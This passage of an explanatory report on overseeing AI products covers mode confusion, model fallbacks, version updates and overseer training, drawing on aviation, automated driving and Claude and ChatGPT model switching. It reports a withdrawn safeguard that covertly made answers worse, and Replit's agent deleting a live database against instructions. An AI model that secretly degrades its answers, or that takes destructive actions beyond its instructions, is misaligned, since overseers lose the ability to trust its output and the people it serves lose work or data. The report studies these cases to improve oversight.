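The office can also check whether her trust in one product has affected her trust in the other. After a serious error by the research assistant, it could compare how many of the sorter's filings she overrules before and after. If she overrules more while the weekly sample shows the same error rate, the assistant's error has probably made her distrust the sorter too. If she spends less time on each of the assistant's memos after a long run of well-sorted post, and the memos have not improved, her trust in the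 sorter may have made her trust the assistant more. She may also be tired or have become quicker at reading the memos.

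## Knowing which mode or model is at work

Even if the claims handler keeps her expectations of the four products separate, she can still be wrong about one of them, because a single product can behave in more than one way. Suppose the payment agent proposes payments in one setting and makes them in another. If she thinks it is proposing payments when it is making them, she may not check its list until after lunch, when the money has already been sent.

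A mode is a setting or state that determines how a product behaves or what authority it has. Mode confusion means believing a system is in one mode when it is in another. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits, and more recent studies cover partly self-driving cars. AI products that switch between models create the same problem.

### How people lose track of a mode

Sarter and Woods studied how pilots use cockpit automation for NASA. In *How in the world did I ever get into that mode?* (1993), they argued that adding modes gives operators more to keep track of, and that more autonomous systems make new kinds of mode error possible.

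*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a later book the two co-wrote, defines a mode error as doing something that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. It happens only when a person has lost track of the mode and the device responds differently to the same input in different modes. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player, but turns off the television because the remote is still set to control it. Some people get so tired of this that they go back to separate remotes.

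With the remote, the cause is a setting that persists after its user has forgotten it. Another common cause is that two modes look alike. An Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992, and slides from the consultancy SA Technologies list the crash as a possible mode error. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. A system can also change mode without a command, when it reaches a preset limit or as a side effect of something the operator did for another reason.

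### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 belonging to Asiana Airlines crashed while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, and 49 passengers and crew suffered serious injuries. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the crew lost automatic control of the plane's speed:

1. The crew mismanaged the descent, so five nautical miles from the runway the plane was well above the normal path.
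2. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed". The plane was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it started to climb instead.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which can control speed automatically, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not.
4. The pilot pointed the nose down and the plane descended faster. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that the autothrottle was in HOLD.
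5. The plane became too slow and too low. The crew realised this but were late in abandoning the landing.

This case has two of the usual causes. The altitude setting persisted, so the pilot's command had the opposite effect from the one he wanted. Then, when he tried to correct the climb, he unintentionally changed the autothrottle's mode.

Mode confusion was only part of the explanation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB's probable cause also included the mismanaged descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and the delay in abandoning the landing. The NTSB listed the automation's complexity and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors. GBH (2014) reports Asiana's view that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the plane fast enough, and that the system should have been designed to do so.

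A pilot who knew nothing about HOLD could still have seen on the airspeed indicator that the plane was too slow. Likewise, if the handler checks the office's bank account every hour, she will see money leaving it, whichever mode she thinks the payment agent is in.

### Sixteen drivers and three ways of driving

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, had 16 people drive a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes on a city highway in Gothenburg. They could drive manually, at Level 2 (supervised) or at Level 3 (unsupervised until the car signals the driver to take over). Level 3 worked only on certain stretches, and the car announced when it was available. At Level 3, a second driver hidden in the back seat was actually driving the car.

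All 16 regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control, and the researchers explained both systems beforehand, much as a car dealer might. The drivers still made these mistakes:

| What the driver did | Times | When or why |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | Did not understand that the car had to offer it first |
| Kept hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | Two of the three drivers concerned did so throughout; one was still working out how the levels differed |
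| Took hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | In two cases the driver seemed to be testing the car; in the others she may have mistaken the mode or its rules |
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | Pressed the brake or accelerator, then did not know why the system had stopped |
| Was unsure of the mode after taking over from Level 3 | 3 | Only at the first takeover; two drivers expected Level 2, but the car was in manual |

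Some of these mistakes are more dangerous than others. A driver who keeps her hands on the wheel at Level 3 is only doing unnecessary work, but one who lets go at Level 2 may have stopped supervising a car that needs it. The two who expected Level 2 after a takeover were closest to the Asiana crew's position, because they were counting on help the car was no longer giving.

Confusion after a takeover did not recur, but some drivers kept switching Level 2 off by accident or trying to start Level 3 in the wrong place. The display did not explain what had gone wrong, so they had little to learn from. Kim and colleagues suggest that the display should explain why an error occurred when a driver repeats it.

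A study of 16 people cannot establish how common such errors are, and nobody in it drove a car with fewer modes for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Feldhutter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between partial and conditional automation (Levels 2 and 3) than when they had only partial automation. Adding a mode can therefore make the existing modes harder to use.

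No single rule for what happens after Level 3 suits everybody, either. In a 2024 survey, drivers preferred to return to manual driving. The Volvo did this, but two of its drivers did not expect it. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing one rule and keeping to it so that people can learn it.

### What the drivers already believed

In *Mind Over Matter*, the same team (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) looked for the causes of the mistakes in the same drives by comparing the video recordings with what drivers said at the wheel and in interviews afterwards. They classified the errors differently and counted 64, of which 25 were mode confusion. They traced 24 of those 25 to a misunderstanding of what each system was for. Some drivers treated Level 3 as an aid that they still had to supervise, and some treated Level 2 as hands-free.

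Each participant had driven with two displays. The team designed the second to improve on the first, with clearer cues about what the system could do and who was responsible. The total number of errors barely differed, with 31 on the first display and 33 on the second. Mode confusion accounted for 10 of the errors on the first and 15 on the second.

In most of the remaining errors, drivers did something the car did not need or could not accept, such as trying to start Level 3 in the wrong place. The researchers traced these errors mainly to what drivers had read about other automated cars, to trust in the car beyond the conditions it was designed for, and to habits carried over from their own cars. One driver said of the system, "You can use it anywhere, everywhere", though the researchers had explained before the drive that this was not so.

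Displays may still be useful despite this result. Five people made all 37 errors of this kind, the team used judgement to assign each error to a single source, and a driver who formed a wrong idea with one display may have kept it when she switched to the other. But a display that names the mode correctly may not help a driver who does not know what that mode requires of her. The handler would have the same difficulty with a screen that reads "assisted payments" if nobody had told her whether the assistance includes sending the money.

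### A car that ignored the accelerator

The cars in both Gothenburg papers were partly simulated. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research institute TNO tested a BMW 740d that was already on the market. They wanted to know whether an approval authority could check a car for mode confusion by going through every mode change and asking what the driver might misperceive. The car's Level 3 mode, Personal Pilot, drives in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h.

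In one test, the traffic ahead sped up a few seconds after Personal Pilot had started, and the car prompted the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. At Level 3, the accelerator works only if the driver is holding the steering wheel, and his touch was too light to register as a grip. He believed he had taken control, but the car was still at Level 3. The design follows the United Nations regulation on such systems, so the team suggests that the rule itself may cause confusion. A spoken reminder to grip the wheel might have helped.

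In another test, the driver got a message that Personal Pilot was "ending soon", with no countdown. This driver was watching the road and responded quickly to the alarm that followed, but someone reading email might have assumed that "soon" allowed half a minute. The owner's manual did not specify how long a driver would have, and it was unclear about which mode the car would be in afterwards. The team had also enabled the green steering wheel lights that the manual described for the assisted modes, but they never came on during the tests.

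These demonstrations used TNO's own test drivers, so they provide no error rate, and other drivers took over without difficulty when there was less urgency. But the accelerator test shows that even an attentive operator can be wrong about the mode, because the system has not accepted her command. If the handler types "stop" into the payment agent's chat window, but transfers can be cancelled only with the payment system's own button, she may think she has stopped a transfer that is still going out.

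### When ChatGPT changes model

An AI product can switch to a different model without changing its name or interface. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing such a system in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system could move a message to a model that OpenAI considered better suited when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

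The Decoder reported that users otherwise received no notice. It also described one user's tests in which harmless personal messages often went to a stricter model. Some critics found this patronising, and others wanted OpenAI to be more open about when and why it switched models.

The arrangement combined two causes of mode confusion, because the models shared one window and the user had not commanded the change. The model could also change from one message to the next, so she could not check it once and assume it would stay the same for the rest of the conversation. Naming the model on request helps only a user who already suspects a switch. If the office's letter-drafting chatbot worked this way, a letter to a family whose house had burnt down might come from a model the handler had never tested, while the routine letters before and after it came from the usual one.

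### The Fable 5 fallback

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made most switches between models visible. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request and can trigger a fallback, the automatic handing of a request to another, usually weaker model. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8, and the possible triggers were requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and suspected distillation, which means using a model's output to train a competing one. Anthropic promised in its launch announcement to inform users of each fallback and reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved one.

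Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes what currently happens when a conversation switches from a Fable model to an Opus model. The user sees a notice, and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and it may fall back again if the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers that trigger the switch check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user did not type can cause it.

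This is much better for an overseer than ChatGPT's arrangement in 2025, but the weaker model stays selected after a fallback. Suppose the handler's research assistant runs on Fable 5 and she uploads a medical report on a poisoning claim. If the report triggers a fallback at ten o'clock, the weaker model will also answer her question about a burst pipe at three. She can see this from the label on each answer, but only if she is still reading the labels by then.

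The triggers for a switch vary by model and change over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, largely by letting through everyday health questions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 does not fall back on biology questions, while the newer Opus 5.5 hands some of them to Opus 5. The handler therefore cannot use one list of sensitive topics for every Claude product.

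The average fallback rate can also be misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical coding tasks. Fable 5's published score of 84.3% therefore includes work done by Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, scored 88.0%.

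A fallback model matters most for memos the handler has decided not to read. She skips the burst-pipe memos because their error rate, at most 3%, is below her 3.75% threshold. Suppose the fallback model writes one in twenty of these memos and gets 6% of those wrong. The overall error rate would be at most 3.15%, still too low for her to start reading them. The fallback memos would be worth reading because their own error rate is above her threshold, but she could pick them out only if each memo were labeled with the model that wrote it.

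In an office product that another company builds on Claude, whether users can tell which model is answering depends on that company's programmers. The API, the interface through which outside software uses the model, blocks a flagged request unless the programmers have set up a fallback. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for programmers, that the response contains a marker at the point of the switch, but later answers from the fallback model do not. Software that checks only for the marker would announce the switch once and then not show that the fallback model was still answering. Programmers should instead use the record of which model served each answer, because it is reliable.

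### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave no notice, unlike the distillation check, which had a visible fallback from the start. According to Anthropic's system card, this safeguard targeted "frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced language models. The card's examples are pipelines for a model's initial training, systems for training across many machines, and the design of specialised chips. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards.

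*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves Anthropic's original description of one Fable 5 safeguard. Under this safeguard, Fable 5 would keep answering the request instead of handing it to another model, but it would answer less effectively because Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch announcement described the other safeguards but not this one. Anthropic has since rewritten the main description, but the system card still records that the first version of the safeguard changed Claude's capabilities while it was running.

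Critics objected at once, for different reasons. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently giving worse answers. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, opposed the restriction itself and argued that everyone except the leading laboratory should be able to use the top model for such work. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

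Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard to find ways around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic had reasoned that it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms, but it now calls this "the wrong tradeoff".

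An insurance office would almost certainly never have encountered this safeguard. But it was worse than an ordinary mode change for the people it affected, because it gave them no cue, so neither training nor close attention would have helped. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on chip design might have recorded the weakened answers as the model's real ability. A provider that needs to keep the reason for a restriction secret could still disclose that an answer is restricted, which would at least warn the overseer not to judge the product by that answer.

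### Several agents and several permissions

When several agents share a job, they may be running on different models. A main agent often starts sub-agents, which each do part of the task. Bricken and colleagues explain that if one sub-agent in Claude Code triggers a fallback, only that sub-agent moves to Opus, and the rest of the session continues on Fable 5.

If four of the office's document agents worked this way on one large claim and one of them opened a toxicology report, the finished file would combine the work of two models. Each part of the file needs a label naming the model that produced it, because a handler who sees only the name of the model that assembled the file has no reason to read the toxicology summary more closely than the rest.

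Permissions can change while the model stays the same. When told to "clear out the old test files," Claude Code asks for permission first on its default setting, but deletes them without asking if automatic approval is on. A programmer who turns on automatic approval for a harmless job and leaves it on for the next one has the same problem as the person with the universal remote.

An agent told not to change anything can still make any change its permissions allow. Replit's assistant deleted a live database despite such an instruction. The person who gave the instruction may think the agent is in a "no changes" mode, so an overseer needs to see the agent's permissions as well as its instructions.

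### Working rules for the office

The office can begin by removing modes it does not need. It could replace the payment agent's two settings with two agents that have separate logins, one to propose payments and one to make them. The office would then have another product to maintain, but the handler could no longer mistake one setting for the other in the same window.

For the modes that remain, her screen should show which model produced each piece of work and what the product can do without her. The Gothenburg drivers mostly misunderstood what the modes were for, so a name or a coloured light is probably not enough. "Pays up to $2,000 without you" is harder to misread than "assisted mode". The software should take this information from the payment system's permissions and the record of which model answered, because the agent's description of its state may be wrong.

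The product should also log every change of model or authority, with the time, the old and new state, and the cause. If a memo turns out to be wrong, the office can then find other memos the same model wrote. The cause matters because people who do not know why a mode changed tend to trigger the change again, as the drivers did with Level 2.

An increase in a system's authority should require deliberate confirmation. In the BMW, a driver at Level 2 starts hands-off driving by letting go of the wheel once the display shows the function is ready. The TNO team had expected the change to be automatic, based on the manual. The Gothenburg Volvo required a long press on two buttons to start Level 3, which is harder to do by accident. A decrease in authority can usually take effect at once, as long as the handler learns that she now has more to do.

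A fallback needs separate treatment because the replacement model is weaker but may keep the same permissions. Anthropic lets users of its own apps turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the request or chooses another model. The office could leave switching on for a product that only writes memos and turn it off for one that can act. Each pause needs the handler's attention, so an office that runs many agents may not be able to turn switching off for all of them.

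Finally, the office can test whether the handler knows which mode she is overseeing. Van der Ploeg and colleagues reviewed the available methods for measuring mode confusion and found none that measures it alone. A slow reaction may be due to tiredness, questionnaires depend on people's own judgement, and interrupting someone with a question changes how she works. They describe a combined method that tests what drivers know about each mode and records where they look and how they drive.

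A simple version for the office is to stop the handler at random moments, cover the status line and ask which model is at work, what it can do without her and what she would have to do if it failed. The last two questions are necessary because she could name the mode correctly and still misunderstand it. Twenty correct answers in a row would be encouraging, but she could be wrong up to about 14% of the time, by the method she used in her product trials. Some of the questions should come an hour or two after a switch, when she may have forgotten the notice.

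## Training people for several products and for updates

A handler needs to know which model is in use and where it fails. What she learned about the previous version may no longer be true. The AI Act's duty to support staff's AI literacy does not specify how much training a second product or a new version requires. Aviation regulators have had to answer a similar question for pilots who fly several versions of an aircraft.

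### How a pilot qualifies on a second aircraft

In the United States, the pilot in command of a large aircraft or a jet needs a type rating, a permanent endorsement for that type. Advisory Circular 120-53C, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), explains how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats new versions. The manufacturer lists the differences between an aircraft that pilots already fly and the new one, then proposes training on those differences. A Flight Standardization Board of FAA staff evaluates the proposal.

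In one test, pilots who know the old aircraft fly the new one without any training, to show whether the two handle alike. In another test, pilots take the proposed training and a flight check, then fly in realistic airline conditions, because a short check covers only some of what they know. The board publishes minimum levels of training and checking. Each airline bases its own programme on these minimums, and the FAA must approve it.

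| Level | Minimum training | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page | None at the time; later routine checks cover it |
| B | A lecture, video or computer tutorial | An oral or written test, or a computer self-test |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the system concerned | A check on such a device |
| D | Practice of whole manoeuvres in a device that simulates flight in real time | A check of the differences in such a device |
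| E | Training in a high-fidelity full flight simulator or the aircraft | A full proficiency check, unless the board specifies otherwise |

Level A is for changes that would not affect safety if the pilot forgot them or never read about them. The most demanding difference between two aircraft sets the minimum level for the pair, so one Level D change makes the minimum Level D even if every other change is Level A. Training and checking can have different levels. In one of the FAA's sample tables, a new way of tuning the radio needs Level C training but only Level A checking.

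Two versions of an aircraft approved under the same type certificate share a type rating if their differences need no more than Level D training. If a difference in basic design or handling needs Level E training, the versions have separate ratings. Some added equipment, such as a head-up display, may need Level E training without leading to a separate rating.

Pilots also need recent practice. US airline pilots must normally have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. If the FAA has designated two aircraft as related, it may let practice in one count towards the other. The board can also set time limits for practising emergency procedures that routine checks might never include.

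By this reasoning, reading memos should not count as recent practice in overseeing the insurance office's payment agent. A handler who has not reviewed payments for three months should practise on a test copy before she approves real ones. If the office bought a second claims-research assistant, she would need to learn the particular ways it fails, but she would not have to relearn how to read a policy.

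### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a flight-control function that the previous generation of 737s did not have, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It acted without a command from the pilots, relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

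The FAA's board required Level B training for pilots moving from the previous generation, so they could qualify with a computer course and no simulator session. According to the US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, Boeing had a commercial interest in this outcome because it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

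In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The published report by the FAA's training evaluators did not mention MCAS, and neither did US airlines' manuals and training materials. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the evaluators about MCAS, including its ability to operate at low speed. A jury acquitted one pilot in 2022, and prosecutors did not charge the other.

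Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Indonesia's transport safety committee listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training among the contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unintended MCAS activation. Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the other alerts that a failed sensor could set off.

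After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to stop the unwanted movement of the tail. This was in effect Level A training, and the second crash happened four months later. Besides the problem with training, the system itself was also dangerous, because one bad sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, on condition that airlines install new software. The software compares readings from two sensors, activates MCAS only once for each event and limits its force so that pilots can counteract it. Airlines also had to change wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before using it again. Every MAX pilot had to complete new training, including a session in a full flight simulator.

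The 2025 circular incorporates parts of a law that Congress passed after the crashes. Airliner manufacturers should tell the FAA about any system that can, without a pilot's command, operate a safety-critical function or change the aircraft's path or speed, and should explain how that system can fail. The board should consider the combined effect of changes over a design's lifetime, and its tests of larger airliners must include airline pilots with varying experience. An office could likewise require its providers to disclose anything a new version can do by itself, even if they expect the handler never to notice it.

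### What kind of training helps

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of teaching people about adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. The 36 participants were middle-aged or older and had never used either system. Twelve read extracts from owner's manuals. Another 12 received knowledge-based training, a short illustrated guide on a tablet that explained what the systems do and when they fail. The last 12 practised in a simulator with eight situations the systems cannot handle, such as fog, faded lane markings and a stationary car ahead.

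All three groups learned a lot. The scores below are estimates from the researchers' model for middle-aged women answering multiple-choice questions. Participants took the last test after a 30-to-40-minute drive, within a week of the training.

| Training | Before | Right after training | After the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual | 17% | 66% | 63% |
| Knowledge-based | 16% | 83% | 76% |
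| Simulator | 24% | 64% | 66% |

Knowledge-based training produced a significantly larger gain than the manual on these questions right after training, but not on other questions or at later tests. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the guide did not differ significantly from the simulator. On true/false questions, the simulator group initially gained less than the manual group.

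On the road, the knowledge-based group switched on lane-keeping 1.40 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as safer use, but activation counts do not show whether drivers took over when they should have. The groups were also small, and an experimenter sat in the car to help. The study supports giving people a short guide to a system's limits but is weak evidence against simulators, which may teach skills that a quiz does not measure.

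In a study closer to the handler's task, Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people where a language model tended to fail. Before and after the lessons, they asked them whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. Eighteen people got better at anticipating its errors. An earlier study using the same lessons found no gain in accuracy among people working with the model, perhaps because people can suspect an answer is wrong without being able to correct it.

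The lessons also misled people about some subjects. Accuracy at anticipating errors rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions that did not fit. The study had no untrained comparison group, and most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends. Still, the results suggest teaching the handler with real memos, including correct ones that resemble a known failure.

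To judge which failures are worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues measure how many of a model's errors a pattern covers and the ratio of wrong to right answers within it. In the office's trial, flood exclusions accounted for all four of the research assistant's errors on burst pipes and floods. The assistant gave 4 wrong answers and 16 right ones on these exclusions, a ratio of 0.25. This is below the study's cutoff of 0.5, but the researchers accept lower ratios where errors have serious consequences.

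Better models may have fewer error patterns that people can be taught. On a set of school mathematics problems, five patterns met the study's cutoff for GPT-3.5 and covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one pattern met the cutoff, and it covered 11.2% of errors.

### How a better product can make the team worse

An update can make a product more accurate overall but introduce errors in cases where the overseer has learned to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the computer find the right answer, which earned nothing.

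Marvin was initially right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average:

0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents per round

Players could do better by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. A player who knew exactly where it failed would accept only the 80% of answers that were right, and average 3.2 cents a round.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got a version that was right 85% of the time. Suppose all its errors fall where the old version was right, and the player keeps following her old rule. Of every 100 answers she still accepts 80, but now 65 are right and 15 are wrong:

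0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per round

A more accurate assistant would cost her nearly all her earnings. If the new version instead failed only on small blue squares, her old rule would still earn her 3.2 cents, and she could earn 3.4 cents by learning to trust the assistant on large blue squares.

The experiment showed the same pattern. Players whose update introduced unfamiliar errors did worse than players who got no update, while updates without new errors improved results. Performance recovered somewhat as players learned the new error pattern. The handler would probably take longer to relearn, because the players saw the result of every decision, which she does not, and Marvin's failures followed a simple rule.

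Bansal and colleagues also showed that a provider can reduce such disruption by training the updated model with a penalty for errors the previous version did not make. The update could be made somewhat more compatible with the previous version with little loss of accuracy, but greater compatibility led to larger losses.

Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models. Across five updates, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on one programming test, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems in the analysis that its predecessor had solved. After one update, a model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth named the howler monkey instead.

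These errors were hard to predict. The new model's confidence was the most useful for predicting them on multiple-choice questions, but harder mathematics and programming often required comparing the two models' internal probabilities, which an office usually cannot see. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so the rates may not apply to a commercial assistant. The study shows that the conditions for disrupting an overseer exist, but it had no human participants and so did not measure how much harm they do.

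People may not notice when an update changes where a product makes errors. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied heavily on language models from the first trial, and their reliance fell only when they got feedback showing the models' failures. Announcing a new version is therefore unlikely to be enough when it makes errors in different places than the old one did.

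There is some evidence that people start learning again when they know the model has changed. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their wording had become habitual with the old model but grew more varied after the switch, much like that of new chatbot users. However, these users chose to switch, and varying their wording doesn't mean they checked answers more carefully.

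Much of the benefit of a new model can also come from users adapting to it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports experiments in which 3,750 people wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. In a task with a clear goal, about half the improvement after an upgrade came from people changing their prompts, but in an open-ended creative task, most of it came from the model.

People who have learned what the old model cannot do may never ask the new one to do it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that such habits can hide an improvement, and that a better model can appear worse. In its example, two models handle 90% of routine writing requests successfully, but the newer one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the older one on 30%. The newer model's better replies encourage users to ask for harder things, so its average success rate over two rounds is about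 81%, compared with 87% for the older one. The office should therefore test both versions on the same claims rather than compare error rates before and after an update.

### A difference table for the research assistant

Suppose the provider replaces the model behind the research assistant. Before switching, the office runs its settled claims through both versions and lists every answer that went from right to wrong. It reruns those claims a few times to see whether the errors are consistent. The old model's results here come from the handler's page, and the rest are invented.

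| Difference | Old model | New model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipes | 0 wrong in 100 | 2 wrong in 100, both about empty homes | Supervised trial; she reads every memo |
| Flood exclusions | 4 wrong in 20 | 1 wrong in 20 | Notice: keep reading every memo |
| Scanned policies older than 2010 | Often misread, so she types out the clauses | 20 of 20 read correctly | Notice: she can use the scan, but checks the clause |
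| Missing policy page | Says so in the first line, or invents an answer (7 in 20) | Says so in a note at the end, or invents an answer (2 in 20) | Briefing |
| Stated confidence | Refers to the whole memo | Refers only to the conclusion | Briefing |
| Permissions | Cannot change a claim file | Can record a coverage decision | Supervised trial; permission stays off until she passes |

The new model makes 3 errors in 120 memos on burst pipes and floods, down from 4. But the handler has been reading only the flood memos, where she catches 80% of errors. The old model's 4 errors were all in flood memos, so an average of 0.8 would get past her. The new model makes 1 error in the flood memos and 2 in the burst-pipe memos, which she doesn't read, so an average of 2.2 would get past her. At $500 per error, the average loss rises from $400 to $1,100 even though the new model is more accurate.

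Two errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%, which is above the 3.75% at which reading these memos becomes worthwhile. They don't prove that the new model is worse on burst pipes, but she should go back to reading all of these memos until she has better evidence.

A notice is enough if forgetting it would waste time but not cause anyone to miss an error. For example, if the handler forgets that the assistant has improved on floods, she will only be more suspicious than necessary. Changes she has to understand, such as the new meaning of the confidence figure, need a briefing. It might take 20 minutes and include memos from both versions and a short quiz.

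She needs a supervised trial when an update brings new failures in work she has stopped checking, or any new authority to act. She first reviews practice memos containing plenty of planted errors and learns the right answer after each one. A colleague then checks a sample of her live reviews for two weeks. Following the aviation rule, she can oversee the new version alone only after she completes the training for the most demanding row, even if the other five rows require only a notice.

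The office should also recheck the confidence figures. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) tested AI models that score recordings of voice assistants. A replacement model ranked recordings about as well as the previous one, but its scores for two qualities averaged more than a point below those of human raters. Similarly, a new research assistant might still give its weaker memos lower confidence, but the memos it rates at 80% might be correct more or less often than before. The study recommends checking a small sample before any new model goes live.

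### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

AI products change far more often than aircraft. The 737 MAX arrived about two decades after the previous generation. In two of the updates that Sheng and Lu studied, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the new version came only three months after the old one. At that pace, four products would need 16 difference tables a year. If each table took a day of testing, they would take the office more than three working weeks a year, not counting training.

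No regulator compares two versions of a claims-research assistant or decides what training its overseer needs. The office has to rely on the provider's account and its own tests, without the published training minimum that an airline can build on. The 737 MAX also shows that an official evaluation can fail when the manufacturer withholds important information.

An aircraft manufacturer can list most of the differences between two versions of a plane because its engineers designed them. Retraining a model can change answers that nobody meant to change, so even an honest release note may omit the differences that matter most to an overseer. Unlike an airline, the office can run hundreds of old claims through both versions cheaply and without risk, but only if the provider keeps the old version available until the comparison and the staff training are finished.

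## Choosing between one standard, separate standards and a common minimum

The insurance office now has trial results, a level of review and a training plan for each of its four products. It still has to decide how much of this can go into a single rule for the claims handler. Lawmakers and professional bodies face the same decision for everyone who oversees AI at work. They could require the same conduct for every product, reduce duties as a product becomes more reliable, increase duties as it becomes more capable and autonomous, or set a common minimum and add to it for particular products. Each approach has defenders, though most of these defenders have one kind of work in mind rather than all AI products.

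### Four positions

The California Court of Appeal requires lawyers to read every case they cite in a court filing, whatever tool found it. For high-risk AI, a technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC similarly calls for "a qualified human in the loop" to authorise automated decisions, according to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023). The best argument for a single rule is that it works even if the overseer knows little about the product. A provider cannot use marketing to persuade her to check less, product updates do not make the rule outdated, and an auditor can easily see whether she followed it.

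In Opinion 512, the American Bar Association lets lawyers check some work less when a tool has worked well for them. The European Parliament went further in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Laux reports that Parliament proposed an amendment telling overseers not to interfere when doing so would increase risks or worsen the system's performance. The final Act has no such exception.

The argument for reducing duties is that an overseer can make a good product worse. In the test with planted errors, the handler caught 80% of the flawed memos and rejected 10% of the sound ones. Suppose she replaces one in five of the sound memos she rejects with a wrong one. If the product gets 1% of 1,000 memos wrong, she corrects 8 of the 10 errors, but she also rejects 99 sound memos and replaces about 20 of them with wrong ones. The number of wrong memos rises from 10 to about 22. If the product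 gets 10% wrong, her review cuts the number from 100 to about 38. On these figures, review reduces errors only when the product's error rate is above about 2.4%.

However, error counts don't measure how serious each error is. The payment agent is the most reliable product in the office, so it would get the least checking under this approach, even though each of its errors costs $20,000.

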